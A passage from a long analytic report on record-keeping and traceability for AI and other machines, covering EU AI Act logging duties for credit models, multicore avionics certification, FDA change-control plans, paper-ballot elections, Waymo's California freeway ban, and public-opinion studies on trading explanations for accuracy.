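Somebody also has to notice when the limit is near. Kashif and colleagues propose logging the weight-change ratio, which is the share of its weights that a chip changes in a given period. This could help, because an operator could slow down or isolate any chip whose ratio exceeded a set threshold. The ratio suits Article 12 well, because the article requires logs that help people identify substantial modifications, and CEN's draft has a clause on events that indicate them. Recording the ratio also takes few resources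 and doesn't reveal the weights themselves.

But the ratio can't show whether a modification is substantial. If a chip changes 0.5% of its weights each day for 200 days, the daily figures would be the same whether it changed the same few weights repeatedly or every weight once. A single large change to an important weight could also do more harm than thousands of tiny ones. The bank would need to combine the ratio with regular tests on a fixed set of invented applications, with learning switched off so that the chip didn't learn from them.

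A digital chip with on-chip learning could therefore meet most of the duties if its maker included a way to save the weights and pause the learning. Meeting them would be harder with an analog chip that learned continuously, because its operator could restore an earlier state only approximately.

### Which machines the duties affect

The duties require different levels of record, and some concern a system's design rather than any particular run. The effects below are for a machine that makes loan decisions.

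| Duty | Level of record | Effect on different machines |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Event log | Leaves most machines alone; burdens analog and learning chips, which need regular tests to show that they still match the approved version |
| Documentation, instructions and accuracy (Articles 11, 13 and 15) | Description of the design, data and tests | Burdens devices whose copies differ, because tests on one copy may not hold for another |
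| Human oversight (Article 14) | Inputs and outputs, with warnings during use | Leaves most machines alone if an employee can override their decisions |
| New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) | Event log, plus test results or saved weights in practice | Leaves fixed models alone; burdens chips that learn within declared limits; in effect excludes learning without limits |
| Explanation in the EU (Article 86 and data protection law) | Reasons a person can follow | Burdens all neural networks, and noisy or changing ones most; may exclude nanowire networks |
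| Reasons for refusing credit in the US | Reasons a person can follow, with inputs and outputs kept for 25 months | Much the same as in the EU |
| Explanation in China | Reasons a person can follow, with processing records kept for three years | Much the same as in the EU, though the law specifies less about the explanation |

None of these duties expressly requires a bank to store intermediate states or keep enough information to replay a decision, which are the records that are hardest to produce on unconventional hardware. A quantum computer would not break any of the rules merely because its states can't be recorded. Replaying a decision matters indirectly, because running the model again with different figures is often the easiest way to find the reasons for it.

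Language models that reason in hidden states also start from much the same legal position as those that reason in words. None of these rules requires a written chain of thought, and a bank that has one must still find out whether it gives the real reasons for the refusal.

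## When have such demands changed the machines that were built?

None of the duties on credit models requires a bank to use or avoid a particular kind of chip. In other fields, regulators and buyers have changed which machines engineers built, or at least how they used them. The clearest case is aircraft, where software must finish on time as well as give the right answer.

### Aircraft computers with most cores switched off

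Nearly all new processors have several cores, each of which can run its own program while sharing memory and internal connections with the others. Suppose a program that adjusts a rudder takes 4 milliseconds when it runs alone and has to finish within 10. If a program on another core is loading maps from the same memory, the rudder program has to wait for access. If the waiting triples its running time, it finishes after 12 milliseconds and misses its deadline, even though its results are correct.

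Aviation engineers have to show that a critical program finishes on time even in the worst case, whereas most programmers care about the average running time. VanderLeest and Thompson (2021), in *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics*, explain that four cores come close to four times the speed of one only if their programs use separate resources or strictly divide the shared ones. In one study they cite, an attack designed to clog part of a shared cache (a small, fast memory close to the cores) slowed a program 300-fold. That would stretch the rudder program's 4 milliseconds to 1.2 seconds. This is an extreme case, because ordinary aircraft software isn't designed to slow other programs.

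Engineers can't reliably calculate the worst case, because it depends on exactly when each program uses the memory and on details that chip makers sometimes keep secret. VanderLeest and Thompson instead run programs that flood one shared resource at a time, and measure the delay. On one customer's eight-core system, starting such a program froze the whole operating system. VanderLeest and Thompson work for Rapita Systems, which sells these tests, but aviation regulators describe the same problem.

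The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released a position paper on multicore processors, CAST-32, in 2014 and a revised version, CAST-32A, in 2016. Its European counterpart, EASA, then issued guidance in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the FAA issued its own in AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). The two are substantially identical, according to Green Hills Software's *AC 20-193 Overview*. Neither is binding, and a manufacturer can propose another way to meet the safety rules.

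Under the guidance, the manufacturer identifies each "interference channel", meaning any property of the chip through which one program could disturb another, and shows that it has dealt with the effects. If it can show that no program ever takes more than its share of time and memory, it may test the programs separately. Otherwise it has to use the real chip, with all the other software running, to test any program exposed to interference. Changing one program could then mean retesting others.

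The FAA defines determinism more strictly than computer scientists usually do, because the outcome must also arrive within a specific period, repeatably. Its guidance doesn't cover two common ways of using a chip more fully: moving programs between cores while they run, and simultaneous multithreading, which lets a single core work on several programs at once. The FAA also warns that letting a chip slow down or switch off cores to save energy "might not be desirable" for safety-critical software, so here predictability directly conflicts with saving energy.

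Many developers avoid the extra work by switching off all but one core, according to Rapita Systems' *Using a single core of a multicore processor*. On a four-core chip, this leaves three quarters of the computing capacity unused. Developers can't easily buy single-core chips instead, because manufacturers have moved away from them, according to a bulletin from the USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness.

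Green Hills Software, which sells an operating system for aircraft computers, dates the first civil certification of software running on several cores at the highest safety level to 2021. In almost all earlier certified systems with multicore chips, everything ran on a single core. Desktop computers had begun using several cores around 2005, so the demand for predictable timing seems to have delayed aviation by about 16 years, although aircraft makers are slow to adopt new electronics for other reasons too.

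### Processors with predictable timing

In 2007 the computer scientists Stephen Edwards and Edward Lee proposed precision-timed processors, which are meant to make timing repeatable down to a single tick of the chip's clock. Conventional designs aim for good average speed, potentially at the expense of repeatable timing, as *A high-level synthesis approach for precisely-timed, energy-efficient embedded systems* (2024) explains.

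*Deterministic Memory Abstraction and Supporting Multicore System Architecture* (2017) lists the design's main parts. The processor switches between several programs in a fixed rotation. It replaces the cache with a scratchpad, a fast memory whose contents the software chooses, so the time to fetch each item is known in advance. Programs also get their own sections of main memory and don't have to wait to use them.

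Suppose four programs take turns on a chip with 100 million clock ticks a second, and each turn completes one instruction. A program of 50,000 instructions then takes 2 milliseconds every time, whatever the other three are doing. If those three have nothing to do, their turns go unused, although the program could finish in 0.5 milliseconds by using them. A later version, FlexPRET, reduces this waste by keeping fixed turns for critical programs and giving spare ones to programs without strict deadlines.

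*PretVM* (Lin, Jellum and colleagues, including Lee, 2024) moved the idea into software. The system works out a schedule before a program runs and sets limits on the program's worst-case timing. It accepts only programs whose timing can in principle be predicted, but it needs no special chip.

Precision-timed processors have had little influence on the mainstream market. Aircraft makers probably buy too few chips to change what manufacturers design for phones and data centres, so the demand for predictable timing has mostly changed how aircraft makers configure ordinary chips.

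### Medical software that stops learning before sale

In medicine, the efficient option is software that keeps learning from new patients, but American regulators at first approved almost none of it. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described the AI-based software it had approved so far as typically "locked". The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result every time for the same input and doesn't change with use. Taken literally, this definition would exclude a language model on a busy server, because its output for the same input can vary even if its weights never change.

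Locking makes a device easier to test and its decisions easier to replay, but it can reduce accuracy. Hospitals buy new scanners and their mix of patients changes, so a model that stays the same slowly becomes less suitable. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that, under the European rules, the paperwork and expense of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell static models. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of harmful incidents in the United States can't capture a gradual decline because such a decline isn't a reportable event.

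The American answer was to approve changes before they happen. A 2022 law allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, describes three parts:

- a list of the intended changes
- the methods for making and testing each one, including the results it must achieve
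- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The manufacturer needs no new application for a change that follows the plan, but will probably need one for a change that departs from it. The FDA recommends including only a few specific, testable changes in the plan. It will consider software that updates itself automatically, preferably within stated limits, but warns that this adds complexity.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve's developers retrained the model and tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training. The retrained model had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original version and do no worse than that version for particular groups of patients. It was also locked, so an auditor could still replay a diagnosis if the developers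 kept both versions.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers conclude that there must be unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may also have had no changes in mind, and the FDA authorised the first plan only in the third quarter of 2023.

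Use of predetermined change control plans is growing, at least in radiology, where 22 of the 34 AI devices with plans received clearance in 2025. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the public summaries didn't mention continuous monitoring or how far performance would have to fall before the manufacturer retrained the model. The FDA may have this information, but hospitals can't use it to compare devices.

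China's regulator has kept the stricter rule that medical devices can't learn while in use, and it requires identical inputs to produce the same results, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A neuromorphic chip with on-chip learning could therefore be used in a Chinese medical device only with its learning switched off.

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is a harder test because its outputs vary. As of June 2026, the FDA didn't appear to have authorised any device that uses it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In August the agency asked for comments on accepting more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA has suggested this before but has been reluctant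 to do it in practice.

### Did credit rules keep lenders on simple models?

For decades, most American lenders used points-based scorecards, but the duty to give reasons may not be what kept them from using more complex models. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, was selling scorecards in the late 1950s, and the duty dates from the 1970s. Simple models also ran easily on the computers of the time, and bank supervisors found them easy to examine.

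The duty has more visibly affected the design of complex models. Equifax, a large American credit bureau, patented a neural network in which each factor can push the score in only one direction. If the refused applicant's debts fell from 1,100 to 1,000 euros a month and nothing else changed, such a network could never lower her score. The lender can then rank the factors by how much each one reduced the score. However, the network can't learn patterns in which more of something is good up to a point and bad beyond it.

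Other methods leave the model unchanged and calculate the reasons for its scores afterwards. One of the best known, SHAP, comes from Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP measures how much each factor adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added.

Suppose that a typical applicant scores 0.70 and the refused applicant, who differs only in her debts and job, scores 0.58. If the typical applicant had the refused applicant's debts, she would score 0.62; if she had the refused applicant's job instead, she would score 0.69. The debts therefore lower the score by 0.08 if they are changed first and by 0.11 if they are changed second, an average of 0.095. The job lowers it by 0.01 or 0.04, an average of 0.025. The two averages add up to the whole difference of 0.12, and the letter should give the debts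 as the main reason.

Two factors require four scores, but 30 factors require about a billion, so programs use shortcuts or estimate the result from a sample. The reasons can then depend on which shortcut is used. In 2022, researchers from Stanford and the non-profit FinRegLab tested several companies' explanation tools on credit models. Some tools reliably identified the important factors, but none was best at everything.

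Lenders may also lose less accuracy than they fear by using a simple model. In 2018 FICO ran a contest to explain complex models that predicted whether people would repay loans secured on their homes. A team that included Cynthia Rudin of Duke University instead entered a model that people could follow directly, and reported that it was about as accurate as the complex ones. The contest used a single dataset with 23 factors, so complex models could still do better with richer data.

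The evidence suggests that the duty led companies to develop restricted networks and explanation methods for credit. The evidence that it kept lenders on simple models is much weaker, because the duty has applied to the whole American market for about 50 years and there is no comparable group of lenders without it.

### Why elections went back to paper

After the disputed 2000 US presidential election, many counties bought touch-screen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory. The machines could report totals within minutes and needed no printed ballots. In 2006, about 18,000 ballots cast on such machines in Sarasota County, Florida, had no vote recorded for Congress, in a race decided by 369 votes. A recount could not show whether voters had skipped the contest, overlooked it on a badly designed screen, or had their votes lost by the software, because it could only read the same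 memory again.

More detailed logging would not have been acceptable, because the obvious way to trace an electronic vote is to record who cast it, which would end the secret ballot. With paper, voters can check their ballot before dropping it into a box, where nobody can connect it with their name.

In 2006 Ronald Rivest and John Wack called the requirement software independence, meaning that an undetected error in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable error in the election result. Florida required paper ballots for most voters from 2008. The Netherlands gave up its electronic voting machines the same year, after campaigners showed how easy they were to tamper with. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. Ireland spent more than 50 million euros on voting machines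 that it never used nationally and later scrapped.

Most American counties still count ballots with scanners, so they have kept most of the speed of machine counting. Officials can check the scanners afterwards by drawing paper ballots at random. Suppose the scanners report 55% for the winner and 45% for the loser. In one standard method, auditors start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.1 for each ballot they draw for the winner and by 0.9 for each ballot for the loser, and stop when the score reaches 20. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the scanners were right, auditors need to draw about 600 ballots on average, whether the state has a million voters or ten million. With a margin of 1 percentage point instead of 10, they need about 60,000, and a full hand count may be simpler.

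Some voting machines let people vote on a screen and then print their choices on a paper ballot. The paper guards against machine errors only if voters check it. In a 2020 experiment, University of Michigan researchers secretly altered one choice on each printed ballot, and only about 7% of voters reported the error to a poll worker. An audit of those ballots would have confirmed the altered votes. Filling in the ballot by hand avoids this problem, although some disabled voters need the machines.

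Some countries have decided differently. Brazil has voted on machines without a paper record of each vote for decades, and in 2021 its lower house rejected a proposal to add one.

### Caches and guesswork in ordinary processors

Outside aviation, almost all computers use features that make timing hard to predict, such as caches. If reading from the cache takes 4 clock ticks and reading from main memory takes 200, a program that finds its data in the cache 97% of the time waits about 10 ticks on average. Without the cache, it would wait 200 ticks every time, which is perfectly predictable but 20 times as long, and few laptop users would accept that.

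Processors also use speculative execution, which NorthPole's fixed schedule makes unnecessary. If the bank's program has to check whether a score is at least 0.60 and the score hasn't yet arrived from memory, the processor predicts the answer from earlier cases and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the work done since the check and starts again from there.

Neither feature changes the result. The bank's program gives the same score whether or not its data was in the cache, so the bank can still replay the decision bit for bit. Only the running time varies, by a few millionths of a second, which doesn't matter to a loan applicant.

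In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws involving speculative execution that let a program steal secrets such as passwords. A discarded guess leaves traces in the cache, and an attacker can work out what data the processor had touched by timing its own reads. An ordinary log of the program would not show this, because it does not record the discarded steps. Manufacturers and software companies responded with patches that slowed many tasks by a few per cent and some by much more. Manufacturers kept speculative execution because removing it would have made processors far slower.

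### Driverless cars and the freeway ban

Waymo's driverless cars carry passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas, although nobody can follow every step by which their neural networks control braking and turning. The main argument for allowing them is their safety record. In an analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to June.

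The figure comes from the company and depends on which human drivers count as comparable. It is also an average over all kinds of road, so it could hide a weakness in an unusual situation. The distance is too short for a firm comparison of deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about three over it at the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo replied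 that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries.

A ban is compatible with a better average safety record, because a car can be safer than a human driver on most trips and still respond dangerously to a row of traffic cones. Workers on a closed road also bear that risk without having chosen to ride in the car, and its better average elsewhere doesn't protect them.

California could see that Waymo's cars kept entering the closures, so it didn't need to know why. It could also act easily, by restricting Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, though the order applied only in California. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company had now halted freeway rides in the state over safety for the second time in 2026.

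Records still matter to the engineers who must correct the fault. California law requires driverless cars to save their sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The requirement didn't apply to the Highway 101 incidents, because nobody crashed. Waymo may well have kept the data anyway for its own use.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Machine | Worst likely harm | Who bears it | How people can check results | Permission before use |
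|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft processor | A crash with hundreds of deaths | Passengers and crew | Failures are too rare to count, so mostly by analysis and stress tests | Yes |
| Medical software | A missed disease | Patients | Tests on cases with a known diagnosis | Usually |
| Credit model | An unfair refusal | Applicants | Only after years, and only for people who got loans | Not for the model itself |
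| Voting machine | The wrong winner | Everyone | Recounting paper, if there is any | Usually |
| Cache and speculative execution | Stolen data | Computer users | Comparing outputs with those of a simpler processor | No |
| Driverless car | Deaths on the road | Passengers and other road users | Crash rates over millions of miles | Yes, in California |

The severity of the possible harm doesn't alone explain when demands for accountability changed the machines. California allowed driverless cars on the road without requiring an account of each decision, even though the cars can kill people. American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, although a refusal injures nobody.

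Whether failures are common enough to count explains more. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take 27 years to fly that many hours, so nobody can establish such a rate by waiting for crashes. Engineers have to argue from the design instead, which is much easier if the computer's timing is predictable. Road crashes that cause injuries are common enough to count within a few years, so a car company can offer statistics.

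A high overall accuracy rate doesn't help someone who needs an answer about a single case. Even if the machines are accurate 99.9% of the time, an applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, and a losing candidate wants proof that this count was right. In both cases people demanded something they could examine themselves, a letter with reasons in the first and a box of ballots in the second.

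A regulator that issues licences can require predictability before anyone is hurt, and can quickly withdraw permission afterwards. Processor makers don't need a licence, so they could adopt caches and speculative execution as soon as customers wanted the speed. But licensing doesn't always favour traceable machines, since California licensed driverless cars largely on their results. Lenders don't need approval for each model, yet they still changed their designs because the law gave every refused applicant the right to know why.

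## Would people give up traceability for better, faster or cheaper results?

Regulators, courts and companies made most of those decisions on other people's behalf. Researchers have also put similar choices to the public, and to job seekers, welfare claimants and people acting as loan officers. Many people will give up an explanation for a more accurate answer, especially in medicine, but their willingness depends heavily on the kind of decision. Nearly all these studies concern explanations, the highest of the five levels of record. Researchers have hardly ever asked the public about event logs or replays.

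### Explanations against accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans rated twenty uses of AI from 1 to 5 on how important it was that the system was explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. In samples representative of the two countries, ratings averaged about 3.7 and were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones.

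Greater accuracy hardly reduced this wish for an explanation. When 261 people rated systems that were right between 60% and 90% of the time, the average rating stayed above 3.7 at every level of accuracy.

People's answers changed when they had to choose between accuracy and explainability. Nussberger and colleagues gave 112 people, and later another 1,344, a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable AI at one end and a completely explainable but "not at all accurate" one at the other. On average, people moved it towards accuracy. They moved it slightly further when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce, although people had also rated explanations most important in those conditions. The two findings are compatible, because someone who fears a wrong decision may want an explanation but want a correct decision more.

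The preference for accuracy was fairly weak. In both groups the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers probably favoured explanation. The slider also made accuracy hard to reject, because a system that is never right is of little use. Nussberger and colleagues add that their instructions defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

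People seem more willing to give up accuracy when the loss is small and they can read the rule behind a prediction. In *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) asked 154 people, mostly students, to choose between an unexplained prediction and a short written rule, and showed them the estimated accuracy of each. About 80% accepted the rule if it was up to 4% less accurate, about 60% if it was 5% less accurate, and at least 30% if it was 25% less accurate. These losses are relative, so if the unexplained model was right 90% of the time, the rule would be right 86.4%, 85.5% and 67.5% of the time.

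*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two English citizens' juries, whose members had more time to think about the question than participants in the other studies. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry each spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four cases, then voted anonymously for one of three systems. The least accurate system let people trace its reasoning from start to end, which is closer to traceability than anything in the other studies.

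| Case | Below expert accuracy, fully traceable | Expert accuracy, partly explained | Above expert accuracy, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Assessing offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors in Coventry compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. For hiring, they doubted that there was one best candidate for an accurate system to find, and they thought rejected applicants could learn from an explanation. In the criminal case, some doubted that AI could judge at all whether a person might reoffend.

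The jurors' reasons for this split have more to do with whether a right answer exists and what people can do with an explanation than with high stakes. Stakes can't explain the split, because a wrong decision about an offender can also ruin a life. As in the job case, an explanation could help someone refused a loan, who could pay off some debt and try again, but neither jury considered loans.

The comparison between cases was somewhat uneven. In the health cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from job applicants or defendants. The juries were also small, and their choices on recruitment differed. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. Van der Veer and colleagues also told jurors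 that more explanation meant less accuracy, which isn't always true, as the 2018 contest on home loans suggested.

### How much is a faster decision worth?

No experiment appears to have measured how much longer people would wait for a better-documented decision. The closest evidence is about the trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about letting AI decide welfare claims.

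In the first of three studies, Americans compared a public servant, who took eight weeks, with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected more claims. On average, a week saved made up for a loss of 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. In the second study, in Britain, where the stated wait was four weeks, a week saved made up for 5 points. In the third, Americans chose between pairs of AI programs and accepted a loss of about 0.2 points for each 1% off the waiting time. The first two studies give almost the same rate, because a week is 12.5% of eight weeks and 25% of four.

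These averages include both people who were claiming benefits and people who weren't. In the first two studies, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were, and in Britain they did so even though they could earn money for accurate guesses. A bank that surveyed all its customers about keeping fewer records could similarly overestimate support among those refused loans if most customers had never been refused one.

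### Paying for an explanation

In *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI* (2021), König, Wurster and Siewert studied what people would pay for personal AI assistants. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented products with different features and researchers calculate how much each feature affects the choice. According to the version published in 2022, more than 1,000 Germans took part. Participants valued explainability, but a minor cost cancelled out its appeal, and they hardly cared about energy efficiency. König and colleagues conclude that consumer demand is unlikely to bring about explainable, energy-saving AI and that regulation is needed.

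Explanations mattered more in a similar experiment with 833 Japanese adults. Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) reports that transparency affected participants' choices more than performance, monthly cost or energy use. Yet Tomohiro Ioku, who led the research, described transparency as a secondary concern for many consumers and cost as a strong factor. Those statements are hard to reconcile, although an average can hide many people who care mostly about price. The results of a conjoint experiment also depend on the range tested for each feature. Price will matter more if it varies between 0 and 50 euros a month than if it varies between 0 and 5.

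However, a business such as a bank usually decides what record to keep, rather than its customers, and its employees may prefer not to know the reasons for a decision. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with people acting as loan officers, who used an AI system's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Participants were more likely to override the system's most profitable recommendations when they saw explanations revealing that it penalised borrowers who were female or not white.

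When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants still wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan considers this consistent with wilful ignorance. Someone who doesn't know why the system rates a borrower as risky can follow its advice with a clearer conscience. The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, so participants seem to have avoided mainly the uncomfortable explanations, which are the ones an applicant who suspects discrimination would need.

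In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate. Low demand for explanations therefore doesn't prove that they are of little use to the people who decline them.

### Do people value procedure only because it corrects errors?

Appeals are more useful when a system makes more mistakes. If an employer's software wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 qualified applicants, appeals can reverse at most 10 of those rejections, but if it wrongly rejects 30, they can reverse up to 30. People who want appeals only to correct errors should therefore value them more in the second case.

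In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this with 1,919 American job seekers. Each chose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly varied features.

| Feature | Increase in the chance that applicants chose the system (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
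| Wrongful rejections of 10% instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and then a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

The value of an appeal did not rise with the error rate. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change of less than 5 points as negligible, and the change for appeals was within 3 points. The changes for explanations, audits and the right to ask for a human were also below 5 points. This is good evidence against the idea that people value such procedures only as a way to correct errors. It fits the view that people also want a procedure to treat them with respect, but applicants may instead have doubted that appeals would work at a company with so many errors, or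 assumed that a company offering appeals made fewer errors than it stated.

Applicants placed little value on the audit and more on things they could use themselves. This matters for traceability because many of the more detailed records are mainly useful to auditors. An appeal also needs a record, but a human reviewer could often work from the original application, which is included even at the lowest level of traceability.

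In the British welfare study, by contrast, telling people that claimants could appeal to a public servant had no detectable effect on their preferences, although they believed it. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Dong and colleagues mentioned the appeal to only one of two groups, whereas the job seekers saw systems with and without an appeal side by side. People may care about an appeal mostly when something draws their attention to it.

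Germans gave the most weight to accountability in a survey about software that detects tax fraud. Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, showed 1,099 people eight versions of the software, each with a tick or a cross beside seven principles, and asked them to rate how much they liked each version from 1 to 7. A tick for accountability raised the rating by 0.80 on average, compared with 0.64 for accuracy and 0.57 for explainability.

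Accountability here meant only that the tax authority would be fully liable for any damage from false accusations, which requires no record of the computation. A tick for accuracy meant that the software made almost no errors, but a cross could mean any number of errors, so the survey can't show how much accuracy people would give up. Respondents also slightly preferred software that worked without human supervision, the opposite of what American job seekers wanted. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to be less biased in tax investigations.

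Many respondents had no strong view. Kieslich and colleagues left out 104 people who gave every version the same rating, and classed 24% of the rest as indifferent. With those 104 included, about 31% showed little or no preference, although some of them may have been rushing through the survey.

### Why use is weak evidence of consent

More than a billion people now use AI systems whose steps they cannot follow. ChatGPT alone had almost 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to Starke, Dauth and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Visual Nudges and User Trade-Offs for Sustainable Computing in AI Interfaces*. Economists often trust what people do, their revealed preferences, more than what people say they want. On that view, people may tell researchers that they want explanations but not really mind going without them.

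But people's choices only show what they prefer among the available options. Someone who wants help with a letter can't usually pick a slightly slower chatbot that keeps a replayable record, so their use of an ordinary chatbot is poor evidence that they would reject the slower one. Much everyday use also concerns things that nobody would need to reconstruct, such as a recipe. Everyday use does suggest that people don't insist on a record for small tasks, which agrees with the low ratings for organising pictures.

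People may want reasons only after something has gone wrong. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) studied explanations that tell people what change in their data would have changed the result, the kind the EU's Court of Justice suggested. These explanations were unpopular unless the result was bad, such as a refused loan.

She also chose only the bank, and the bank chose the model. Job applicants are in a similar position. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which about two thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help with hiring decisions. By 2025, 43% of American organisations in another survey were using AI for some personnel work, so a person who needed a job might have trouble avoiding it. In Wang and colleagues' own sample, 7.8% of job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate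 but still intended to apply to employers that used it. Most people's answers were more consistent, so the effect is modest.

Surveys have nearly the opposite weakness. The job seekers gave up nothing for an explanation or an appeal, whereas a real appeal takes time and a real record uses storage and energy. Surveys therefore probably overstate how much people want a record, while everyday use understates it. Chan's experiment is more convincing than a questionnaire because it involved real loans and bonuses, but its participants were judging other people's applications, not their own.

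### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked people to trade traceability for energy savings. The German and Japanese experiments came closest, because they varied explainability and energy use in the same choices. But they concerned personal assistants rather than systems that make decisions such as whether someone gets a loan, and they didn't test event logs or replays. Conjoint experiments also usually vary each feature independently, so participants can see products that are both explainable and energy-efficient, with no sign that improving one quality might reduce the other.

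Starke and colleagues tested whether people would choose energy saving over other benefits, but traceability wasn't one of them. They asked 93 people, mostly under 35, to choose between versions of a chatbot's answer that differed in speed, quality and environmental impact. Participants picked a low-impact version 21% of the time. Random picking would have given 33%, since three of the nine possible versions had a low impact. However, none of those three offered high quality. The low-impact share was 24% when each version came with a picture of a plant, healthy for a low impact and dead for a high one, and 18% without the pictures. If a drawing can affect choices this much, researchers have to be careful about how they describe the saving in any experiment on energy.

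An experiment on traceability could use a small real application instead of an imaginary one. Participants would fill in a form to apply for a bonus of 20 euros, and a model would accept or refuse them. Beforehand, they would choose which of two machines should run the model. The machines would differ in:

- the level of record they kept, from inputs and outputs alone to reasons a person can follow
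- the energy they used
- their rate of wrongful refusals
- who received the money saved on electricity, the participant or the operator

The most important pairs of machines would differ only in their records and energy use, and the machine with the better record would always use more energy. Each kind of record would need a separate test, because someone might gladly give up a replay but refuse to give up reasons.

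The researchers would have to show the energy saving both as a percentage and as a total. A chip that scores a loan application with 0.2 joules instead of 1 saves 80%, but over a million applications that is only about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, enough to boil roughly two litres of water. A language model that used 1 watt-hour per application instead of 5 would also save 80%, but its total saving would be 4,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity a European household uses in a year. People might reasonably give up a record for the second saving but not for the first.

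After the decision, refused participants could contest it using whatever record their machine had kept. Everyone would then choose a machine for a second application. The model would wrongly refuse some qualified people at random, and the researchers could compare them with similar people whom it had accepted. If the refused group more often chose the machine with the better record the second time, that would support the idea that everyday use hides a demand for records. The researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%. The experiment might underestimate how much a real applicant would want the record, because a 20-euro bonus matters much less than a 20,000-euro loan.

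Other participants should play the bank, choosing a machine for the applicants and keeping the money it saves. In practice, banks choose the hardware, and the loan officers in Chan's study avoided explanations when their own pay was at stake. If the participants playing the bank chose machines with poorer records than the applicants did, the difference would roughly measure how much traceability applicants lose when banks choose.

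## Is it fair to ask of machines a record that people cannot give?

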